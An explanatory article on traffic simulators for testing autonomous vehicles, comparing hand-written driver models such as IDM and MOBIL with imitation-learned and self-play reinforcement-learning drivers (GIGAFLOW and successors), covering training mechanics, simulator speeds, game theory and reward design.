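# Learned interactive driving in traffic simulators: multi-agent reinforcement learning in place of hand-written rules, and its limits for testing autonomous vehicles

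## Simulated traffic and hand-written driver models

A traffic simulator is a computer program that moves virtual cars, cyclists and pedestrians over a map. Traffic engineers use simulators to study jams, and developers of autonomous vehicles use them to test driving software, which steers one vehicle while the simulator controls everyone else. For decades engineers hand-wrote the rules for when virtual drivers brake, turn or let someone in. Since 2025 research groups have shown that virtual drivers can instead learn to make these decisions by practising in traffic made up of copies of themselves, and that the learned drivers match or beat hand-written ones on standard benchmarks. It is harder to judge whether a test among learned drivers is good evidence about driving among people, and doing so takes some knowledge of the hand-written models they replace.

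Autonomous vehicles are tested in simulation because road trials are expensive, put other people at risk, and rarely produce the most informative encounters. A simulator can repeat one difficult merge a thousand times and run successive versions of the software through exactly the same merge. Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) go further in *When Planners Meet Reality*, calling it unethical to evaluate automated driving systems directly in public traffic.

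The vehicle under test is the autonomous vehicle, or its driving software, whose behaviour the simulation is meant to assess. A simulated road user, which research papers usually call a "sim agent", is any other driver, cyclist or pedestrian in the simulation. The planner is the part of the driving software that decides the vehicle's path and speed. Many simulators test only the planner and give it the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly. Leaving out the cameras and laser scanners makes these simulators much faster.

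A policy is a function that maps what an agent observes to what it does next. It may be a neural network with millions of parameters or a one-line formula, so a hand-written driver has a policy too. In reinforcement learning an agent improves its policy by trial and error. At each step it receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts the policy to raise the long-run total

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

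where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and ten decisions a second, a crash ten seconds away weighs about 37% as much as a crash now. The feedback can come late. Bacchiani, Molinari and Patander (2019), in *Microscopic Traffic Simulation by Cooperative Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car that gets its reward only once it has completed a manoeuvre or hit somebody, and the learning algorithm has to work out which of the many earlier actions deserve the credit.

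The last distinction is between open-loop and closed-loop testing. In an open-loop test, a program compares the path a planner proposes with what a human driver did in a recording, and the proposal has no effect on what happens next. In a closed-loop test, each action changes what happens next. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (Jiang, Kulic and colleagues, 2026) models this for a robot among people, where the next state of the world depends on the present state, the robot's action and the actions of all the humans around it. If the humans' actions are fixed in advance, the loop is only partly closed, because the robot can change its own situation but not what the humans do.

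Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, sort the older ways of simulating other road users into hand-designed agents, recorded data, and driving models learned from data.

### Replaying recordings

The simplest source of simulated traffic is log replay. A car with sensors drives through a city, and developers extract the paths of the road users it met and replay them in simulation. The motion is really human, including the hesitations, and replaying it takes very little computation. But the recorded drivers were responding to the car that made the recording. If the vehicle under test slows down a second earlier than that car did, the driver behind carries on as before and may run into it.

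Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, counted how often this happens. They ran four published planners through 55 city scenes in 656 pairs of episodes, each pair starting from the same state, once with replayed traffic and once with traffic that reacts. Under replay, 39 to 47% of episodes ended in a collision. The planner was not at fault in 195 episodes, nearly all of them rear-end collisions. That count depends partly on the fault rule, which excuses a vehicle that a faster one hits from behind. Only 6% of these collisions followed braking harder than 4 m/s², so hard braking by the planners explains few of them. With reacting traffic, the number of episodes with a collision that was not the planner's fault fell from 195 to 9.

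Collisions that were the planner's fault rose from 113 to 139. Li and colleagues present this in their abstract as a sign that replay hides planners' own errors, but their confidence interval for the difference includes zero. Each reacting car follows its recorded path and speed until something blocks it, then brakes according to a formula from 2000. Li and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether this matches real driving.

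### The Intelligent Driver Model

That formula is the Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, introduced it to explain jams on German freeways, and wrote it for a single lane. It gives a car's acceleration from its own speed and from the car ahead:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\,(1 - \text{speed term} - \text{gap term})$$

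where

$$\text{speed term} = (v/v_0)^{\delta}, \qquad \text{gap term} = (s^*/s)^2, \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| $v$ | the car's speed; $dv/dt$ is its acceleration | 10 m/s |
| $v_0$ | the speed the driver would choose on an empty road | 15 m/s |
| $a$ | maximum acceleration | 1.5 m/s² |
| $\delta$ | exponent that sets how acceleration fades near $v_0$ | 4, as in the original paper |
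| $s$ | actual gap to the car ahead, bumper to bumper | 20 m, then 8 m |
| $s^*$ | desired gap | 17 m |
| $s_0$ | minimum gap, kept even at a standstill | 2 m |
| $T$ | time gap the driver keeps to the car ahead | 1.5 s |
| $\Delta v$ | own speed minus the speed of the car ahead | 0 |
| $b$ | comfortable braking deceleration | 2 m/s²; drops out when speeds are equal |

The 1 in the bracket represents full acceleration. The second term reduces the acceleration to zero as the car nears its desired speed, and the third reduces it as the gap closes, eventually making the car brake. Suppose the car travels at 10 m/s, 20 m behind another car at the same speed. The speed term is $(10/15)^4 \approx 0.20$ and the gap term is $(17/20)^2 \approx 0.72$, so the car accelerates at $1.5 \times (1 - 0.20 - 0.72) \approx 0.12$ m/s². It slowly closes the gap and, if the leader holds its speed, settles about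 19 m behind.

The last term of $s^*$ grows when the car approaches something slower. Stopping before a stationary obstacle at distance $s$ takes a deceleration of at least $v^2/2s$. An IDM car brakes more gently than that when it has room and harder in an emergency, and in both cases its deceleration then moves towards the comfortable value $b$. If the brakes can deliver the deceleration the formula requires, the car never hits its leader. *Twenty-Five Years of the Intelligent Driver Model* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) concludes that this guarantee makes IDM, or any other collision-free following model, unsuitable for evaluating driving safety, because engineers cannot use such a model to estimate how often drivers make mistakes. Simulator users tend to overlook this limitation.

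If a third car cuts in at the same 10 m/s, leaving a gap of 8 m, the gap term jumps to $(17/8)^2 \approx 4.5$ and the car behind it brakes at about 5.6 m/s², from one simulation step to the next. If the third car is travelling at 8 m/s instead, the desired gap grows to nearly 23 m and the formula gives a braking rate of about 11 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can achieve on a dry road. Treiber and Kesting (2010), in *An Open-Source Microscopic Traffic Simulator*, concede that IDM drivers overreact to cut-ins and point to a modified version.

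The IDM car's late reaction is a bigger problem than its overreaction. In the two or three seconds before it reacted, while the other car drifted towards the line with its indicator flashing, the IDM car was still accelerating at 0.12 m/s². The only other traffic the formula accounts for is the vehicle ahead in the same lane, so the other car has no effect until it counts as that vehicle.

### Changing lanes

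IDM does not model steering, so simulators often add MOBIL ("minimising overall braking induced by lane changes") for lane changes. As Treiber and Kesting describe it, a driver considering a change makes two checks, both using accelerations from the car-following model. The safety check calculates how hard the car that would end up behind in the new lane would have to brake, and rules out the change if this exceeds a fixed limit. The incentive check takes the driver's own gain in acceleration and adds a politeness factor times the combined gain or loss of the followers in the old and new lanes. The driver changes lanes only if the total exceeds a small threshold. A politeness factor of zero models a selfish driver, and a negative factor models an aggressive one. An extra term can add a keep-right rule.

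A MOBIL driver that limits the braking it imposes on the car behind to, say, 4 m/s² would never make the cut-in in the example, which would force that car to brake at 5.6 m/s². So when every driver follows both rules, an IDM car rarely has to brake that hard. In a test, however, the vehicle under test does not follow these rules and can make such a cut-in.

### A special case for every junction

An engineer can patch the cut-in problem, for example by treating a car in the next lane as a leader when its indicator is on, perhaps with reduced weight. The simulation then needs a rule for cars that signal but stay in their lane, and another for cars that change lanes without signalling.

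Much of the history of IDM consists of such patches. The formula does not account for traffic lights, so *Safe and Efficient Coexistence of Autonomous Vehicles with Human-Driven Traffic* (2025) places an invisible stationary car at a red light, calculates one acceleration for the light and another for the real car ahead, and uses the lower. This does not work for a give-way sign, where the invisible car would have to vanish at the right moment. The review by Zhou and colleagues lists variants with reaction times, memory, random noise, and a softer response to cut-ins. New variants still appear, including *SEIDM* (2026).

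The list of rules becomes unmanageable at junctions. At a merge, neither driver is yet ahead of the other in a shared lane, so a rule must decide who goes first. At a roundabout, Bacchiani and colleagues point out, the widely used simulators SUMO and Vissim make a car yield to everyone already inside. The car does not try to get another driver to let it in, and if the driver with right of way is also yielding, it waits forever. A timer would break the deadlock, unless two cars with the same timer set off together. An unprotected turn, across oncoming traffic without a green arrow, needs a minimum acceptable gap, which may never come in dense traffic. People then edge forward until an oncoming driver slows, so the rules must cover the edging, the oncoming driver's response, and how sure the turning driver should be that the slowing is an invitation.

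In all these cases, drivers influence each other. In IDM the leader affects the follower but not the reverse, which is reasonable for a queue. In a merge, each driver's best move depends on the other's next move, and distance and speed difference don't capture that. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *SMARTS*, use the example of a double merge, where two streams enter a short shared stretch of road from opposite sides and each has to leave on the other side. A driver must decide whether to force its way over without an adequate gap, and judge whether another car is moving into its lane so that the two can trade places. They think hand-written rules are unlikely to scale to this. They were launching a platform for learned drivers, which gave them a reason to favor this view, but the double merge example supports it on its own.

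The missing inputs can make IDM cars too passive in some tests and, at junctions, too aggressive. Hagedorn and colleagues observe that the cars are so passive that a planner can score points for progress by cutting in and making the car behind brake. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) shows the opposite problem at junctions. One IDM car follows the centre of its lane through a turn and into the path of the vehicle under test, and another forces its way through every time because it is not programmed to yield to that vehicle.

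Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested their own driver in 44,097 scenarios of Waymax, a simulator in which the other cars follow recorded human paths at speeds set by IDM. It had 187 collisions. They attribute 55.6% of these to unavoidable behaviour by IDM cars, such as swerving into their vehicle, and five to their driver. They classified the collisions themselves, but released videos of every one. The swerves are consistent with IDM cars following recorded lane changes even when another vehicle now occupies the lane.

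### What the rules do well

IDM is still used despite all this, for good reasons. It takes only a few arithmetic operations per car per step, and engineers can measure most of its six parameters on a real road. It is also easy to audit, unlike a neural network. A single ratio, 17/8, explains why the car in the example braked at 5.6 m/s², and an engineer can predict what the car would do at a gap of 9 m or 7 m.

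Evidence supports the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) in freeway traffic, the setting it was built for. Treiber and colleagues studied about a hundred traffic breakdowns on German freeways. They simulated stretches of up to 13 km using only the flows and speeds measured at the two ends, and reproduced the different kinds of jam qualitatively by varying one parameter, the time gap $T$. Even here, the model fails to match experiments with lines of 25 and 51 cars, which Zhou and colleagues review in their history of IDM. In the experiments, speed swings grow quickly at first along the line and then level off, while in IDM they grow faster and faster.

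IDM traffic is also stable. In the eight-second simulations of Peng and colleagues, no IDM cars left the road and 0.17% collided with one another, compared with 4.79% and 0.44% for the learned traffic they propose as a replacement. The rates in the recordings themselves are 4.36% and 0.40%, so some of these "errors" must be noise in the data or people driving over kerbs. IDM cars hit the vehicle under test more often than the learned cars did, 2.33% against 1.45%, because of the same problem at junctions.

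When Hagedorn and colleagues tested planners on lane changes in increasingly dense traffic, the rule-based ones tended not to attempt the manoeuvre, while many with learned components failed abruptly. A simple controller is enough for a motorway with no lane changes. SMARTS therefore uses driver models that need little computation across most of the simulation, and switches to more capable ones only inside marked regions where the interaction matters.

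### Learning from recordings

Imitation learning replaces hand-written rules with a policy, nowadays usually a neural network, trained on many hours of recorded human driving to predict what a human would do next. Hagedorn and colleagues used a model called SMART, which predicts driving much as a language model predicts text. It has a vocabulary of 1,024 short pieces of motion and predicts the next piece from the scene so far. They trained it on 150,000 recorded scenarios from nuPlan, a widely used planning benchmark. Every half second, each car in their simulation made the move the model rated most probable.

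SMART traffic resembles real traffic far more closely than IDM traffic does. Over an eight-second run, SMART cars were on average 0.75 m from where the recorded cars had been at the same moment, while IDM cars were 9.6 m away. A large error doesn't prove bad driving, since a driver might reasonably have done something else, but SMART cars also respond to vehicles in neighbouring lanes, which IDM cars cannot do.

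A policy trained by imitation tends to drift, because it has trained only on situations that human drivers got themselves into. Its first small error puts it in a slightly unfamiliar situation, where its next prediction is slightly worse, and the errors compound. The effect is clear in planners trained by the same method. In *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes nuPlan, an imitation-trained planner scored 0.52 in open loop, ahead of 0.30 for a planner that simply follows IDM. In closed loop with replayed traffic, it lost to the IDM planner by 0.47 to 0.73.

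Different versions of imitation-trained traffic can also give the same driving different scores. Peng and colleagues and Hagedorn and colleagues each replaced nuPlan's IDM cars with learned ones and tested the recorded human driver's trajectory on the same set of hard scenarios. The trajectory was replayed, so it could not react to the other cars. Both groups scored it at about 69 out of 100 in IDM traffic, but in learned traffic Peng and colleagues scored it at 86 and Hagedorn and colleagues at 64. The most likely reason is that Peng and colleagues used the learned model only for the cars that interact most with the vehicle under test and replayed the recorded motion of the rest. Their traffic therefore stays close to the recording, and the human's trajectory still fits it.

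One remedy for drift is to let the imitator drive in the simulator during training, so that it learns to recover from its own mistakes. Self-play also lets drivers learn from their own mistakes, but without using recorded driving.

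## Driving as a game learned against copies of oneself

In self-play, copies of one policy drive every car in the simulation, and training improves that policy in the traffic the copies create. Each copy's performance depends on what the others do, so researchers describe the problem as a game.

### The rules of the game

The formal name is a partially observed stochastic game. At any moment the world is in a state $s$, which includes every road user's position, speed, size and destination, and the colour of every traffic light. Agent $i$ receives only an observation $o_i$, which covers part of that state, and its policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)$ gives a probability for each action $a_i$ it could take. All agents act at once. The next state depends on the present one and on everybody's actions, through a transition probability $P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$, and each agent gets its own reward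 $r_i$. Agent $i$ tries to maximise

$$J_i(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_N) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_{i,t}\right]$$

This is the usual discounted total, averaged over chance, but it now depends on every agent's policy as well as agent $i$'s own.

If all agents had the same reward, the game would be purely cooperative. If one agent's gain were always another's loss, it would be purely competitive, like chess. Traffic is neither, as Yan and Liu (2026), in *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, point out: drivers pursue their own separate aims, but those aims are not opposed. A merge shows the mixture. Suppose cars A and B reach it together, and each can go or yield, with these made-up payoffs (A's first):

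| | B goes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | −10, −10 | 2, 1 |
| **A yields** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

Both drivers want to avoid the crash in the top left corner, and both would rather one of them go than both wait. They disagree only about who should go first.

### One training cycle in GIGAFLOW

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple trained their driver in GIGAFLOW, a simulator and learning program that repeats one cycle thousands of times.

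GIGAFLOW runs 38,400 separate worlds at once on eight graphics processors (GPUs), with between one and 150 road users in each. Its maps are 128 variants of eight synthetic towns from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, made by stretching, shearing and mirroring the originals, which have 136 km of road in total. GIGAFLOW places vehicles at random, one at a time, and rejects any position that is off the road or overlaps another vehicle. Each road user then gets a random destination and up to three waypoints. No encounters are scripted, so two cars meet at a junction only when their routes happen to cross there.

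Every 0.3 s each agent receives an observation, measured from its own position:

- its own speed, acceleration, steering angle and place in the lane
- the 80 nearest points on the road edges, about 1 m apart, and up to 80 points spaced 40 m apart along nearby lanes, each with its driving distance to the next goal, much as a navigation app would provide
- nearby stop lines and traffic lights
- the position, heading, velocity and size of up to 20 of the nearest road users within 200 m

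The GIGAFLOW policy does not observe other agents' accelerations, destinations or driving styles. A driving style is the set of weights an agent puts on the parts of its reward, such as comfort or stopping at red lights, and GIGAFLOW draws these weights at random for each agent. Agents cannot signal, because no action operates an indicator, and the policy has no memory. An agent therefore has to use the current position and motion of the car beside it to guess whether that car is about to move over.

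It then picks one of 12 actions. Each action sets the jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes, to −15, −4, 0 or 4 m/s³ along the road and to −4, 0 or 4 m/s³ sideways. If the policy of a typical car travelling at a steady 10 m/s picks −15 every time, the car is braking at 4.5 m/s² after one step and at the simulator's limit of 5 m/s² after two. It stops after 2.4 s and about 12 m. The simulator turns sideways acceleration into a steering angle and limits how fast that angle can change.

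In a 0.3 s step, a car at 20 m/s covers 6 m and could pass through another car between collision checks. GIGAFLOW therefore traces the paths of the cars' corners during the step and checks whether they cross. It divides the map into squares and compares only cars that share one, which avoids most of the computation.

One neural network with about three million parameters chooses the actions of every road user, from pedestrians to trucks. It encodes each neighbour separately with the same small sub-network, then keeps the largest value across neighbours in each output channel. The network can therefore take neighbours in any order and number, so a policy trained on 20 can take in 40 at test time. Three layers of 1,024 units turn the result into probabilities for the 12 actions, from which the agent samples one. A second network of nearly identical design, the critic, estimates the total discounted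 reward the agent will collect from its current state onwards.

All the agents drive like this for 128 steps, or 38.4 s of traffic. With an average of about 75 road users per world, they collect about 370 million steps of experience in total. Storing every observation would take too much memory, so GIGAFLOW saves the states of the worlds and recomputes the observations when it needs them.

### Working out which actions to repeat

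The learning algorithm has to decide which of those 370 million actions were better than they might have been. It compares the critic's estimate before each step with the reward that followed plus the estimate after it:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(o_{t+1}) - V(o_t)$$

Suppose the critic's estimate was 0.80, the agent pulled out and lost 0.01 for harsh steering, and the estimate for its new position is 0.70. With GIGAFLOW's discount factor of 0.999, $\delta_t \approx -0.11$, so pulling out went worse than the critic predicted. Because the discount factor is so close to 1, agents give a crash ten seconds away about 97% as much weight as a crash now.

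A bad decision may not show up in the very next step. The advantage estimate therefore adds in later surprises with shrinking weights:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\lambda = 0.95$ the weight falls to about 35% after six seconds. The advantage is positive when the action led to more reward than the critic predicted and negative when it led to less.

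Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, then adjusts the network so that actions with positive advantages become more probable and actions with negative advantages less so. The danger is overreacting to one batch of experience. PPO measures the change by the ratio $\rho$ of an action's new probability to its old one, and maximises the average of

$$\min\left(\rho\,\hat{A},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,\hat{A}\right)$$

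where clip holds $\rho$ between 0.8 and 1.2. If an action had a probability of 10% and a positive advantage, the objective stops rewarding an increase beyond 12%. For an action with a negative advantage, it stops rewarding a decrease below 8%. In self-play the clipping has a further use, since a small change in the policy is also a small change in everyone else's driving. PPO also trains the critic to predict better, and adds a small bonus for keeping the probabilities spread out so that agents keep trying things. GIGAFLOW goes through the data three times in batches of 256,000 steps, then throws it away and sends the updated drivers back out.

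Once agents can follow a lane, most steps show a car doing so as the critic predicted, and their advantages are close to zero. These steps barely change the network but take as long to process as a near miss, so advantage filtering drops them before the update. GIGAFLOW finds the largest advantage by magnitude in each round, keeps a running average of these magnitudes, and discards every step whose advantage has a magnitude below 1% of that average. If the average were 3, roughly the scale of a crash for an agent with a high crash penalty, GIGAFLOW would discard steps with advantages between −0.03 and 0.03 and keep the step in the example, at −0.11.

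The filter removes about 80% of steps over a whole run and more than 90% in its early stages. It raised the training rate from 0.53 to 1.2 million steps a second, which implies that updating the networks had taken up about 70% of the computing time. It also seems to improve the drivers. Using roughly 30% of the full computing budget, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that drivers trained without the filter levelled off at a substantially lower score on one CARLA benchmark and failed to reach up to 5% of their goals in time. They had not expected this difference, and attribute it to filtering concentrating learning on rare events, where actions matter most.

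### Partners that improve with the learner

At the start, the network's parameters are random, so the cars drive randomly. Hardly any cars reach a merge, so agents cannot yet learn to merge, but they can learn to stay on the road. Because every car runs the same network, they all improve together, and many begin to reach junctions deliberately. The policy can then learn to correct its mistakes there. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an automatic curriculum, in which the traffic becomes more competent as the policy does, so the interactions get harder without anyone designing a series of lessons.

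A learner that trains with a fixed set of partners may adapt to their particular weaknesses. *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) demonstrates this outside driving. An agent that trained only against one baseline opponent beat it by an average of 14.5 to 0.1 over 20 matches, but lost 0.7 to 14.3 against an agent trained in self-play. A driver that trained only among IDM cars could learn to exploit their passivity in the same way.

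Unlike a better air hockey opponent, who makes the game harder, a better driver in the next lane often makes merging easier by leaving room. Self-play can therefore run out of bad drivers to practise with. GIGAFLOW retains some by randomising driving styles and making a small share of agents brake for no reason or fail to notice other vehicles. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), an attempt to apply GIGAFLOW's ideas to a policy intended for real roads in Tartu, Estonia, lists relying too heavily on other vehicles' cooperation among its drivers' faults.

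Sharing one network among all the drivers makes this training practical. If each of 150 drivers had its own network, the computer would have to run 150 networks at every step, and each would learn only from its own driver's experience. With one network, the computer processes all the drivers in a single batch, and the network learns from every driver's experience. GIGAFLOW makes 7.4 million driving decisions a second this way on eight GPUs. Improving the learner also improves its partners, so they need no separate training. The random styles and vehicle sizes in each agent's input keep the copies from all driving alike.

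### Checking the scale

Many of GIGAFLOW's more complex skills appear only after 100 billion to a trillion training steps.

- **Time driven.** A trillion steps of 0.3 s come to $3 \times 10^{11}$ s, or about 9,500 years.
- **Time taken.** At 4.4 billion steps an hour, a trillion steps take about 227 hours, or nine and a half days.
- **Cost.** The run covers 1.6 billion km. At under $5 per million km, it costs under $8,000.
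- **Speed.** Driving 1.6 billion km in 9,500 years means averaging about 19 km/h, which is reasonable for crowded city streets with traffic lights.

The 9,500 years are the combined time of all the agents. Spread across 38,400 worlds with 75 road users each, they amount to around 30 hours of traffic per world, in episodes of at most six minutes. At 370 million steps a round, the network goes through roughly 3,000 rounds of learning. The filter discards about 800 billion of the trillion steps.

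The $8,000 covers only the final run. Before that, the team trained many policies and watched videos of the crashes to separate the drivers' errors from the simulator's. Once drivers crashed very rarely, rare bugs caused most of the remaining crashes. The simulator counted some cars as having left the road when they had only driven over gaps less than a millimetre wide between neighbouring lanes in the map files.

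Self-play needs varied driving situations as well as many training steps. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares self-play policies trained without human data on different numbers of maps. Among IDM cars, their at-fault collision rate was 42.8% after training on 10 maps, 5.8% on 1,000 and 3.8% on 50,000. Eight towns are enough for GIGAFLOW, probably because its random starting positions, destinations and traffic-light timings produce many different situations in each one. The Tartu drivers trained on a single map and fell short of GIGAFLOW on both CARLA and Waymax. Their developers name scale as one of three main challenges, along with reward design and partial observability.

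### Faster simulators

Several groups have since built faster simulators, which they compare by agent steps per second. One step is one road user advancing by one tick of the simulation. PufferDrive is an open-source simulator written in C. TerraZero, built by Wu and colleagues at the company Applied Intuition, runs the traffic on CPUs and the neural network on GPUs. OpenGigaflow, an open-source system from the car-parts supplier Valeo, the research organisation KE:SAI and New York University, has the highest published speed. Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues report in *Announcing OpenGigaflow* that it reaches 10.5 million steps a second on eight GPUs, and say that a single GPU is now enough to match the original training recipe.

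| Simulator | Hardware | Agent steps per second | Time for a trillion steps | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PufferDrive | one server GPU | 745,000 | 15.5 days | Wu and colleagues |
| TerraZero | one server GPU | 1.3 million | 8.9 days | Wu and colleagues |
| TerraZero | eight server GPUs | 2.8 million | 4.1 days | Wu and colleagues |
| GIGAFLOW, no filtering | eight Nvidia A100 | 530,000 | 21.8 days | Cusumano-Towner and colleagues |
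| GIGAFLOW, with filtering | eight Nvidia A100 | 1.2 million | 9.6 days | Cusumano-Towner and colleagues |
| OpenGigaflow | eight Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 | 10.5 million | 1.1 days | Charraut and colleagues |

These speeds are not directly comparable. Wu and colleagues list GIGAFLOW's speed as 530,000, its rate without advantage filtering, which makes TerraZero look more than five times as fast on eight GPUs. TerraZero is only a little over twice as fast as GIGAFLOW with filtering, which is how its developers ran it. GIGAFLOW's figure also includes the time spent learning, while Wu and colleagues present theirs as the speed of the simulator. The RTX PRO 6000 is a much newer chip than the A100, so some of OpenGigaflow's lead comes from the hardware.

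Papers also differ in how they count steps. *GPUDrive* (2024), which describes an earlier GPU simulator, reports a peak of 2.3 million steps a second. That figure counts every object for which the simulator computes observations; agents that a policy can control are measured separately. Wu and colleagues measured the same simulator at 22,000 steps a second on a server GPU, about a hundred times slower. They attribute the gap to the heavy batching used to reach the peak, which they consider an unrealistic configuration.

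The amount of work in a simulation step also varies between simulators. The version of PufferDrive that Wu and colleagues tested has only vehicles, a single model of how they move, and no traffic lights. *Pictura* (2026), a simulator that renders each driver's view as an image, builds on PufferDrive, and its developers had to add several of GIGAFLOW's features before they could train in the same style. TerraZero has pedestrians, cyclists, trucks with their own tyre physics and working traffic lights, which makes its speed more impressive. However, it runs only about twice as fast on eight GPUs as on one, possibly because the traffic is simulated on CPUs.

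Training learned traffic no longer takes a large budget. If OpenGigaflow can sustain its stated speed through a whole run, training that took GIGAFLOW nine and a half days would take just over one. Charraut and colleagues report that OpenGigaflow's drivers match GIGAFLOW's on planning benchmarks. Eugene Vinitsky is an author of both papers, so this is not a fully independent replication, but the code and the trained drivers are public.

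### What theory guarantees

More steps help only if the process is heading somewhere. Each agent learns in traffic that changes because everyone else is learning, and it is not obvious that this ever settles down. Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. If $\theta_i$ stands for agent $i$'s policy and $\theta_{-i}$ for everyone else's, the condition is

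$$J_i(\theta_i^*, \theta_{-i}^*) \ \ge\ J_i(\theta_i', \theta_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every alternative } \theta_i'.$$

In the merge, "A goes, B yields" is a Nash equilibrium, and so is "B goes, A yields".

Yan and Liu study Markov games, in which every agent observes the full state. They note that such a game may have no equilibrium in which agents act without randomness. For example, suppose one driver wants to overtake on whichever side is open and the driver ahead wants to block. Whichever sides they choose, one of them has a reason to switch. The natural learning method is gradient play, in which each agent repeatedly adjusts its policy in the direction that raises its own total reward. In such a game, it may never converge.

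There is an exception, the Markov potential game. In such a game a single function $\Phi$ of all the policies tracks everyone's incentives. Whenever one agent alone changes its policy, $\Phi$ changes by exactly as much as that agent's own total:

$$\Delta\Phi = \Delta J_i$$

The merge has this property when treated as a single decision. $\Phi$ is 0 when both drivers yield, 2 when exactly one goes, and −9 when both go. If A switches from yielding to going while B yields, A gains 2 and $\Phi$ rises by 2. If B then goes as well, B drops from 1 to −10 and $\Phi$ drops by 11. The drivers want different things, but any change that improves a driver's own result also raises $\Phi$. Yan and Liu draw on earlier theorems that such a game always has at least one equilibrium without randomness and that gradient play converges to an equilibrium.

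Whether traffic is such a game depends on the rewards and on how cars affect one another. The simplest sufficient condition in the paper is that each agent's reward and movement depend only on that agent. The sum of the rewards then serves as the potential, but the cars don't interact. Yan and Liu also give conditions that they say allow for collision avoidance as well as speed and comfort, and apply them to forced merges on a highway.

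Even there, the theorem guarantees an equilibrium without determining which one. The merge has two equally good equilibria, and traffic in which B always goes first does not work for a newcomer who learned that A goes first.

GIGAFLOW is also far from meeting the theorem's assumptions. Its agents observe only part of the state. The theorem assumes that each agent has a table with a separate probability for every action in every state, while GIGAFLOW's agents share a neural network with three million parameters. Gradient play uses exact gradients, while PPO estimates them from samples, clips them and, in GIGAFLOW, discards most of the data. Nobody has shown that GIGAFLOW's randomly weighted rewards form a potential game. Yan and Liu's own experiments also use a shared neural network, so the convergence theorem does not strictly cover them either.

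Sharing one network causes a problem when A and B arrive in perfectly mirrored positions with the same size, style and route, because the network must give them the same probabilities. In the merge's only symmetric equilibrium, each goes with probability 2/13, about 15%. They then both yield 72% of the time, crash 2% of the time, and get past each other smoothly only about a quarter of the time. Perfect symmetry is rare on a road, and simulated cars can choose again 0.3 s later, so the practical damage is probably small. Wu and colleagues still included a form of "population play" in their training recipe, meant to break the symmetry.

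The remaining evidence that training settles is empirical. GIGAFLOW's scores on three driving benchmarks level off during training, as one would expect near an equilibrium. But the training schedule also gradually lowers the learning rate to zero, which eventually stops any policy from changing, whether or not a driver could still do better by deviating from it.

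## What is still designed by hand

Self-play trains a driving policy to collect more reward in a simulated world, and people design both the reward and the world. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe GIGAFLOW's world as simple and say they did not script scenarios, use human driving data or "design delicate reward terms". The claims about scenarios and data hold up, but the one about reward is harder to accept because the reward in their appendix is a sum of nine terms, most of them with a hand-chosen range of weights.

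### The reward in GIGAFLOW

For most terms, the table gives the range from which GIGAFLOW draws each agent's weight $w$ at the start of an episode. The lane term has two parts, so the table has ten rows.

| Term | What the agent gets | Range of $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | +1 for reaching a waypoint or the destination, where it must also slow below 3 m/s | fixed |
| Collision | −($w$ + 0.1 × its speed in m/s) | 0 to 3 |
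| Off-road | −$w$ for leaving the road | 0 to 3 |
| Comfort | −$w$ for each limit it exceeds on braking or accelerating, sideways acceleration, and jerk | 0 to 0.1 |
| Lane direction | a penalty for heading against the lane, which can grow with speed, and a tiny bonus for staying parallel to it | 0.00025 to 0.025 |
| Lane centre | a penalty that grows with distance from a preferred position in the lane | 0.00025 to 0.0075 |
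| Forward speed | up to +0.0025 per second when moving faster than 2.5 m/s along the lane | fixed |
| Reversing | −$w$ per second | 0.00025 to 0.0075 |
| Red light | −$w$ for crossing the stop line on red | 0 to 1 |
| Time | −0.000025 per second, except when stationary | fixed |

Two of these rows are penalties for breaking traffic laws. An agent with the highest weights loses about 2.75 in reward for driving on the wrong side of the road for ten seconds at 10 m/s, more than it gains from two goals. With the lowest weights it loses 0.0025, so it will do this to save a little time. The red-light penalty works the same way. The main text of the paper also mentions a penalty for running stop signs, but the appendix describes one only for red lights. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, by a Tartu team that followed GIGAFLOW's approach, reports that its drivers had no incentive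 to stop at stop signs.

No reward term covers right of way. The collision penalty doesn't depend on fault. If one car pulls out in front of another and they collide, the same formula sets both penalties, and the faster car's is larger even if it had priority. A green light gives no priority either, because lights affect the reward only through the penalty for crossing on red.

Yielding therefore has to come from the collision penalty and from what each agent expects the others to do. If an agent waits two seconds at a junction instead of going immediately, it reaches its next goal about seven steps later, which reduces its return by about 0.007 at a discount factor of 0.999. The penalty for a crash at 5 m/s is 3.5 at the highest collision weight and 0.5 at the lowest. Counting only these amounts, the most cautious agent should wait if it estimates the chance of a crash at more than 0.2%,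 and the most reckless if it estimates the chance at more than 1.3%. The agent that accepts more risk is more likely to go first, regardless of which one has the legal right of way.

### One network, many driving styles

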